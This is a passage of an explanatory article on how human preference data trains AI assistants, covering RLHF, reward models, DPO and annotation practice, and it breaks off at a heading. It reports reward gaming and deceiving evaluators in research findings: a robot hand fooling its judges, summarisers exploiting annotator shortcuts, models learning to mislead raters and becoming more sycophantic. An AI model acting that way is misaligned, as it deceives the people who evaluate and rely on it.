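# Human preference data in training AI assistants: what it does, and its bias, brittleness and labour costs

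## The training steps that turn a text-completion model into an assistant

Human preference data records people's judgements about which of two or more responses from an AI model is better. Developers use it to train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions and carry out written requests in conversation. An assistant starts out as a language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The network learns to do this in pretraining by predicting the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. A model with only this training is called a base model.

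The best-known way to turn a base model into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first write example responses for the model to imitate. People then compare responses the model has produced, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer. Finally, they train the first model to produce responses that the second one scores highly.

### What a base model does with a question

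A base model generates text by drawing a token from its predicted probabilities, adding it to the end and repeating. It therefore treats a question as the opening of a document, and in real documents a question is often not followed by an answer, for example when it is part of a list of questions or a quiz.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows outputs from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, next to those from InstructGPT, the assistant built from it. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. Given a piece of code and a question about the purpose of one list in it, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and picked none of them. Asked "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", it began with another question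 about socks. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3, asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might turn to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang because it is predicting what would come next "on a random webpage". These are all plausible continuations of the prompts, but they don't give users what they wanted.

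The samples exaggerate the gap somewhat. Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts, though not the outputs, to illustrate the behaviour, and GPT-3 answered the question about the code roughly half the time. A user can also get answers from a base model by placing a few questions with good answers before the real one, which makes an answer the likely continuation. The base model therefore already has much of the ability. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the later training as a way to "unlock" what GPT-3 could already do, on the grounds that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so could teach the model little that was new.

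### Supervised fine-tuning

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to a range of prompts, and the model trains on these demonstrations. The model still learns to predict the next token, but every document is now a request followed by a helpful reply. After enough of them, a helpful reply becomes the most probable continuation of a request. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the roughly 40 contractors who wrote the demonstrations.

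Developers usually calculate the training error only on the replies, because they want the model to write replies, not users' requests. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe that a team at Amazon published in full, used 9 million examples containing 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27 billion counted towards the error. The rest were users' messages, system instructions and the output of software tools. The dataset also shows how much practice has changed since 2022. The team commissioned no new writing and took every example from 17 public datasets, several of which contain responses generated by other AI models.

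Fine-tuning on demonstrations comes first because the later steps can only select among things the model already does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, describes a model that was supposed to learn to use a search engine by reinforcement, which means trying things and receiving a score. Its search queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the format check and got the same score, which left the model nothing to learn from. After a short round of fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and scored higher than the failures, so the model could learn without any change to the scoring.

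The weakness of imitation, however, is that its training error measures only how improbable the model found the demonstrator's words, not how much a different word would matter. It does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing another synonym, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, whereas a person who reads both versions sees the difference at once.

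### Collecting comparisons

In the second step, developers give the fine-tuned model a prompt and have it generate several responses, which differ because the model picks each token partly by chance. A paid annotator then says which response is better.

Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so an annotator who reads a prompt once produces 6 comparisons from four responses, or 36 from nine. The researchers collected rankings for about 33,000 training prompts, mostly on responses from the fine-tuned model, with some from later versions.

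The record used in training normally contains only the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, whatever interface the annotator used. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert notes that almost everyone trains on pairs marked "chosen" and "rejected", even where the annotators used a graded scale. The record omits the annotator's reasons and usually the strength of the preference.

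### Fitting a reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response the model tries, and the model tries far more responses than people can read. In the early experiments reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), the model produced two million responses during training, while people made at most 60,000 judgements. Developers therefore use a reward model to score the responses. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with the last layer, which predicts tokens, replaced by one that outputs the score.

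Annotators supply only wins and losses, so something has to connect these to scores. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It assumes that each response has a score $r$, and that the probability of A beating B depends only on the difference between the two:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

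Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess uses the difference between two players' Elo ratings in the same way to predict how often one will beat the other. A gap of 1 here corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until it assigns high probability to the choices people actually made. The quantity they minimise, the loss, is

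$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all recorded comparisons. If the model puts the winner ahead by 2, that comparison adds 0.13 to the sum. If it scores the two level, it adds 0.69, and if it puts the winner *behind* by 2, it adds 2.13. Training therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that the reward model has the wrong way round.

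The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and the zero point is arbitrary. (Stiennon and colleagues set it so that summaries written by people averaged zero.) The size of a gap reflects how consistently annotators prefer one kind of response to another. If they prefer one kind 73% of the time, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1, whether the difference matters a great deal or hardly at all. A small improvement that everyone notices therefore gets a bigger gap than a large one that half the annotators miss.

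The Bradley-Terry model also makes a strong assumption about people. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A has to beat C 88% of the time, because the gaps between their scores add up. Lambert objects that real preferences shift with context and framing, can be circular, and have many dimensions that the model reduces to one number. The model also implies that an annotator's chance of picking the worse response falls towards zero as the gap grows, but people make mistakes at some steady rate however obvious the answer is. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), among the earliest users of the method, therefore assumed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that 10% of answers were random.

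### Training the policy

In the last step, developers train the fine-tuned language model, now called the policy, against the reward model. The policy writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores the whole response. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. In most of the early work the algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each change small. Nobody labels anything at this stage; Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts with no human judgements attached.

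This process goes wrong if left unchecked. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from novels in a positive mood, using an automatic sentiment classifier to score the results. One continuation began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated text like this as very positive because it had been trained on product reviews, which contained nothing similar.

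The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is the average, over responses written by the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under $\pi$ and its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A response that the policy has made ten times as probable as it was at the start gets a penalty of $2.3\beta$, so its score has to be at least that much higher to make up for it.

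Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response, and it keeps the policy's output close to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. In the style experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, annotators judged only how happy or vivid a continuation was, so the penalty was also the only thing keeping the text coherent and on topic.

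The objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Under the best policy, $\pi^*$, each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by the total $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities sum to 1. This policy is the best because the objective can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy $\pi$, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

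A made-up prompt with just three possible responses shows what $\beta$ does:

| Response | Score | Starting probability | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 57% | 28% | 0.2% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 31% | 38% | 5% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 12% | 34% | 95% |

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from its starting point. When it is high, the policy barely changes and the comparisons have little effect. A low value puts nearly all the probability on the response with the top score, which is desirable only if the scores are reliable enough to justify it. Too much optimisation against an imperfect reward model makes responses worse while their scores keep rising, a failure known as overoptimisation.

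The solution also shows that this step reweights responses the starting model could already produce, so a response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its score.

Nobody can apply the formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so reinforcement learning only approximates the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for one task by drawing a very large number of samples and reweighting them. After two million training responses, their policies were still well short of it, but further training closed most of the gap. They either fixed $\beta$ in advance (at 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts) or adjusted it during training to hold the divergence at a chosen level. Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards the policy for still predicting pretraining text well, because without it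 their policies had got worse at some standard language tests.

An accident at OpenAI, described by Ziegler and colleagues, shows that training follows the reward even when the reward is wrong. A code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The instructions told annotators to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model learned to write only those, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

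### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets from comparisons to a trained policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the exact solution above and rearranged it to give the score in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The troublesome term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains of the score, for the policy in training, is $s(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which involves only the policy and its starting point. The loss then has the same form as the reward model's, with $s$ in place of $r$:

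$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of winners relative to losers, most strongly on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. The policy does not generate text during training, so DPO needs much less computation than PPO and is simpler to run. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and replying to single messages. But DPO still needs the same prompts, winners and losers as a reward model, and it learns from bad comparisons just as readily.

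### From simulated robots to current pipelines

The method began outside language. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind built on several years of smaller studies of learning from ratings and rankings. They wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily specify or demonstrate. Annotators watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. With 700 answers, simulated robots performed nearly as well as when they were trained on the task's true score. Atari games took 5,500 answers and gave more mixed results. In the best-known demonstration, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task with no obvious formula, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. The experiments also revealed a problem that the field still faces. When the team collected all the comparisons at the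 start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so rallies never ended.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Training for style needed only 5,000 comparisons, after which annotators preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for positive mood and 86% for vivid description. Summarising went less well. With 60,000 judgements, the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article, yet annotators preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues took that figure as a warning. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and annotators can work faster by checking for copying, so the model may have learned to satisfy that shortcut.

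A year later Stiennon and colleagues tried summarising again, with larger models and much closer supervision of the annotators, and collected about 65,000 comparisons. Annotators preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, and in the 6.7-billion-parameter models length accounted for about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the same steps to the requests of OpenAI's customers, and annotators strongly preferred the result to GPT-3.

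Longer training recipes still include the 2022 sequence. The *Rufus-Air* recipe has eight stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning and ending with RLHF. The six stages between them use reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools, with scores that come largely from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because its score is the easiest to exploit, and a late start gives the model less time to exploit it. They still call the stage RLHF, although an AI judge supplies the score. It raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%, below the 60.3% that the original developer's own assistant reached from the same base model. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference training altogether for reasoning and agent work, where automatic checks can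 determine whether a result is correct.

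## Deciding whether comparisons are needed: what they add to prompts and demonstrations

Comparisons are expensive to collect, so a developer has to decide whether a model will learn anything from them that it could not learn more cheaply from demonstrations or a few examples in the prompt. There are three main reasons to think it will. Judging a response is easier than writing one. Unlike a demonstration, which only shows a good response, a comparison also identifies a worse one. And annotators can compare responses that the model itself produced, so training covers the mistakes it makes.

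### Judging and writing

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a core intuition behind the method, that judging responses is easier than writing them, but gives no measurement of the difference. The intuition is plausible for everyday requests. An annotator who could not write a good wedding speech can usually tell which of two is better without knowing what the ideal speech would be. The preferred response only has to be better than the other, and Lambert points out that a model can learn from a well-labelled pair even when both responses are wrong.

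On harder tasks, judging may still be quicker than demonstrating, but the judgements can be unreliable. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes work by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, although they had unlimited time. In another of its examples, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of towards the object it was supposed to grasp, because the two looked the same on screen.

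### InstructGPT

In InstructGPT, the founding experiment for assistants, Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters using demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning. Annotators then compared the models' responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, which has the same number of parameters, 85% of the time. Part of the gap arises because GPT-3 often doesn't treat a request as something to answer, so Ouyang and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with a prefix that prompted it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team used the one that scored best with the reward model. Annotators still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter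 GPT-3.

Plain GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with the prefix, then the model fine-tuned on demonstrations, then the models trained on comparisons. Annotators preferred the full InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter demonstration-only model about 73% of the time. This is the most relevant figure for judging what comparisons add, because the two models shared a base model and a set of demonstrations. It does not show that comparisons are a better use of annotators' time than demonstrations, because InstructGPT was also trained on rankings for another 33,000 prompts. A fair test would have put the same labour into more demonstrations for the other model.

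The prompts mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0. These models won only 30% and 27% of comparisons against the model trained on demonstrations for 13,000 prompts. Academic collections favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

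InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should come only from text in the prompt (21% of the time, against 41%). The training mainly made it better at following instructions, so its record on toxic language was mixed. It produced about 25% less than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, about the same amount without that request, and much more when the prompt asked for toxic text.

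Fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations used 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations a second) and reinforcement learning used 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French, which Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. Adding a pretraining term to the objective made these declines smaller on every benchmark and raised the score on a test of common-sense sentence completion above GPT-3's. The model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, as it greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

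Anthropic's early assistant, described by Bai and colleagues in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), relied more heavily on comparisons. The team started with a prompt containing 14 examples and trained the model to reproduce the prompt's effect without it. Annotators then talked with the model about any subject they liked and chose between two possible replies. The team repeated this process, collecting new comparisons as the model changed. Lambert cites the early Claude models and Meta's Llama 2 as evidence that several rounds help, though he adds that the need for fresh comparisons is not well documented.

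### The case that a few examples are enough

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) put forward the opposing view in *LIMA*, calling it the superficial alignment hypothesis. They propose that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough.

To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model, Meta's LLaMA, on just 1,000 prompts and responses, with no comparisons and no reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared the resulting assistant, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback,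 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases.

This is impressive for 1,000 examples, but it is little evidence about what comparisons add. LIMA and DaVinci003 came from different base models, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether further training on comparisons improved LIMA. Thousands of unpaid readers had also, in effect, already compared some of the responses by voting on them. The 400 from Stack Exchange were top answers to highly rated questions, each with a score of at least 10, and the fiction came from among the most upvoted posts.

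Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and did no training. They took responses written by the assistant version of Llama 2 and checked how the base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. The assistant's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and were more common near the start. Lin and colleagues then gave base models a prompt with general instructions and three example answers, 1,011 tokens in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for Meta's assistant, which was trained with RLHF. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 4.33, against 4.47 for the assistant version.

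The token count understates the change. At every position, the base model was continuing text that the assistant had written. In a 200-token response, about 16 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three, and one of them near the start can determine whether the rest is an answer, a refusal or another question. Lin and colleagues also drew on preference training when they wrote the prompt. They adapted its instructions from Llama 2's assistant and imitated the numbered lists common in ChatGPT's answers, which they attribute to a reward model trained on human feedback. The experiment therefore shows that a base model can copy a style people like once someone has discovered it.

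### Later tests of the hypothesis

The prompting result replicated poorly on other models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried the same prompt on a benchmark of two-turn conversations, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model scored 6.40, while the official assistant built from it scored 8.74. GPT-4's base model scored 7.96 on the first turn, against the finished assistant's 8.96, but only 5.04 against 9.03 on the second. This was partly because all three examples in the prompt were single exchanges. Two-turn examples raised one 8-billion-parameter model's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below its assistant version's 7.73.

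Zhao and colleagues also found that some of the original success came from a setting that makes the model always choose its most probable token. With that setting, one base model scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with the prompt. But the finished assistants did well under almost any setting.

A more basic problem is how these experiments measure success. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of a set of school maths problems and the maths copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with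 thousands. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells training data and so benefits from the conclusion that more data helps, but the accuracy figures don't depend on anyone's opinion. They undermine LIMA's evidence, which came from preferences, and suggest that comparisons can reward a wrong answer for being more polished than a correct one.

Some of the dispute comes from the word "superficial". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial whatever a model can gain by retraining only its final output layer. That was enough to make a model safer and less toxic, but left a gap in maths and truthfulness. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that knowledge need not take such a simple form, and propose measuring how much information has to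 be added to the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $P$ is a program that can use the model's parameters $\theta$, and $C$ is the length in bits of the shortest such program that reaches score $\delta$ on task $T$. The program might contain a compressed prompt, some training examples or a small set of changes to the parameters. Nobody can compute $C$ exactly, but the length of any program that reaches $\delta$ is an upper limit on it.

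On this measure, adaptation can take very little information. The base models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school maths problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to 72.2%. But the measure counts only the size of the finished program and not the work of finding it, so a preference that fits into a kilobyte might still take tens of thousands of human judgements to discover.

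### Tests of the preference stage itself

None of the experiments on superficial alignment takes a full training recipe and removes only the comparisons. Recent open training reports come closer. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives scores after each stage: supervised fine-tuning, DPO on pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks and AI judges. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model they were:

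| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | + DPO | + Reinforcement learning | + Longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |

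DPO improved maths, programming and chat, but made the model slightly worse at following exact instructions until reinforcement learning corrected this. The team also found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. By the end of the longer run, however, the chat score had fallen back to where it was before DPO.

These results conflict with *What Broke & Why*, which holds that preference training shapes taste well and correctness poorly. The disagreement probably comes from what the pairs contain. The Olmo 3 team built its pairs without anyone judging them. It took the preferred response from a strong model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, and the rejected one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, so the two differed mainly in the quality of their reasoning.

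The same work gives the best evidence that marking a response as worse adds something to demonstrations. Further fine-tuning on the strong model's responses made Olmo 3 worse, because it had already learned what it could from imitating them. When the team paired those same responses with much weaker ones, training on the pairs improved the model. More surprisingly, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model improved by learning from the responses of smaller models. In each pair, a 3-billion-parameter model had written the preferred response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model the rejected one, and training on these pairs raised the larger model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4.

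The evidence is mixed on whether training should cover the model's own output. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained two copies of a model. One imitated responses from a 120-billion-parameter model, and its score on a set of maths problems fell from 87.6 to 83.6. The other wrote its own responses, which a 20-billion-parameter model graded, and its score rose to 89.6. This fits the argument for training on the model's own output, although the second copy also learned from its failures, which imitation does not allow. But Olmo 3 improved through DPO on pairs in which it had written neither response.

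A preference stage can also make a model worse. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that scored lower after DPO on Olmo 3's preference pairs. The model was a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token to a few of its many parts. A mechanism for spreading tokens evenly among the experts had changed the main expert for 54% of tokens. Turning it off cut the figure to 5%, and after this and other adjustments DPO made the responses more helpful without hurting reasoning. A poor result may therefore come from the training set-up rather than the comparisons. Other damage is harder to see on ordinary benchmarks. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO, and that reinforcement learning did not remove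 this tendency.

The case for using comparisons is thus stronger than the case for having people make them. InstructGPT needed people because no existing model could supply the judgements. Today a developer can often get useful comparisons by pairing a better model's responses with a worse model's, although those models may themselves have learned from human preferences. People are hardest to replace where nobody can say in advance which model will give the better response, as with tone, tact or how much detail a user wants.

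### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

When people call human preference data the bottleneck of assistant training, they may mean any of three problems, and the remedies are different.

One kind of bottleneck is that labels are slow or expensive to get. According to Lambert, a contract of about $500,000 counts as small. The vendor might deliver the data in weekly batches over six weeks, and developers often throw away much of the early batches. Vendors have a limited supply of annotators, and customers have to book weeks ahead for those who can judge maths or code. More money, more annotators or a cheaper substitute would relieve this bottleneck.

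The quality of the labels also limits the quality of the assistant. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came from their own instructions, which told annotators to reward humility about uncertain claims, so the reward model learned to favour hedging. More labels collected under the same instructions would have reinforced the hedging. Better instructions can fix a case like this, but Casper and colleagues regard some limits on quality as fundamental, because people cannot evaluate very difficult work well and a model trained on their approval can learn to mislead them.

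The third problem is coverage. Asked the question about eating socks that GPT-3 had failed to answer, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues blame the small number of training prompts with false assumptions. More careful annotators or more labels on the same prompts would not have filled that gap. Long conversations are a similar case, because they take annotators so long that developers have to choose between including them and collecting more or better judgements elsewhere. Developers can't easily tell in advance which gaps will matter. Over 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English and very little of it was code, yet the model could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about programs.

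## Setting up the comparisons: prompts, responses, scales and instructions

InstructGPT handled false premises badly because few of its prompts contained them. A developer who commissions comparisons therefore has to think about the prompts first, then about what to show annotators and ask them.

### Prompts

Real users' requests are the obvious source of prompts, since the assistant will have to handle them, but a new product has no users. Customers rarely sent the original GPT-3 anything like an instruction, so Ouyang and colleagues had annotators invent tasks, some based on the uses people had described when they joined the waiting list. Customers then tried early models trained on these tasks, and their requests supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set. The researchers took no more than 200 prompts from any one customer.

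The annotators had to guess what these customers wanted, or skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website that avoids this guesswork by having visitors type their own questions, talk with two models and vote for the one they prefer. The site collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people between April 2023 and January 2024. However, visitors ask whatever they like, which may not be what a developer needs to teach the model.

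Meta controlled the subject matter for Llama 2 by paying annotators to write the prompts as well as judge the responses. According to the company's report, *Llama 2* (2023), the annotators started with simple prompts and moved on to harder ones that taught new skills. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book, leaves open whether one person should do both jobs, since the writer of a prompt may favour the response that flatters them. But long conversations become impractical if somebody else has to judge each reply before the conversation can continue.

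A team can also reuse public conversations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA, with prompts from WildChat and ShareGPT, two collections of real chatbot conversations. Annotators skipped any prompt that asked for medical, legal or financial advice, and any unsafe request, even one framed as fiction. There are good reasons for each exclusion, but a reward model trained only on this data has no examples of the questions where a bad answer could do the most harm.

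### Responses, and why comparisons go stale

Comparing two nearly identical responses gives developers little useful information, so they try to make each pair differ. Meta took the two responses from different versions of Llama 2 and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using models trained on different mixtures of data, including one that specialised in code.

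Most developers also want the responses to be on-policy. In reinforcement learning, this means the data comes from the exact version of the model about to be updated. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models.

A reward model is reliable only on the kind of text it was trained on. If an early model's answers are all too thin, annotators will nearly always pick the more detailed one, and the reward model will learn to score detail highly. The policy then adds detail until its answers are bloated. Annotators would now choose the leaner answer, but the data contains no bloated answers, so the reward model keeps giving higher scores to more detail.

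*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a general reason why collecting more comparisons of the old responses would not help. When a reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, training finds the approximation with the smallest error on the responses in the dataset. As the policy moves away from those responses, a different approximation would fit better. Even unlimited labels on the old responses would only make the estimate of the old approximation more precise.

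Older or borrowed data is easier to get and more varied, according to the survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024). *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared such data with responses from the model being trained, over two rounds of DPO, and found that the better choice depends on the model. Llama 3 gained more from its own responses, while Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, gained more from other models' responses in both rounds. A third model, Zephyr, did best with other models' responses in the first round and its own in the second. This suggests that a model has to reach a certain standard before comparing its own responses is worthwhile.

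Meta first trained Llama 2's reward models on public datasets while it was still collecting its own comparisons, and kept the public data because it did no harm. For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons it had, but mostly used the latest batches for DPO, which updates the policy directly.

### Delivery in batches

Because comparisons become outdated, developers collect them in batches and retrain the model in between. Llama 2 is the best-documented case. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after checking 180 examples and finding that the fine-tuned model's responses were often as good as the annotators' own. It then shifted its effort to comparisons and collected 1,418,091 of them in 14 weekly batches.

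The first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, as Meta took on more annotators and they became faster. The last four batches contained more than half of the total. Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test the reward models. It trained five successive versions of the assistant with RLHF, and before each new round of tuning it gathered comparisons of the latest model's responses, because the reward model's accuracy could otherwise drop quickly. The work became harder as both responses in a pair improved, and annotators marked a rapidly growing share of pairs as "negligibly better" or "unsure".

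Lambert describes a team buying data from a vendor on a six-week contract. The team and vendor spend the first weeks on calibration, finding out what the instructions fail to cover. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. For this to happen, the team needs to have its training code and tests ready before the first delivery and keep a working model online for annotators to talk to. Without these, it cannot tell the vendor what to change, and may spend the last weeks paying for comparisons of responses from a model it has little confidence in. Postponing is also difficult because annotators are booked far ahead.

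### How many responses to show

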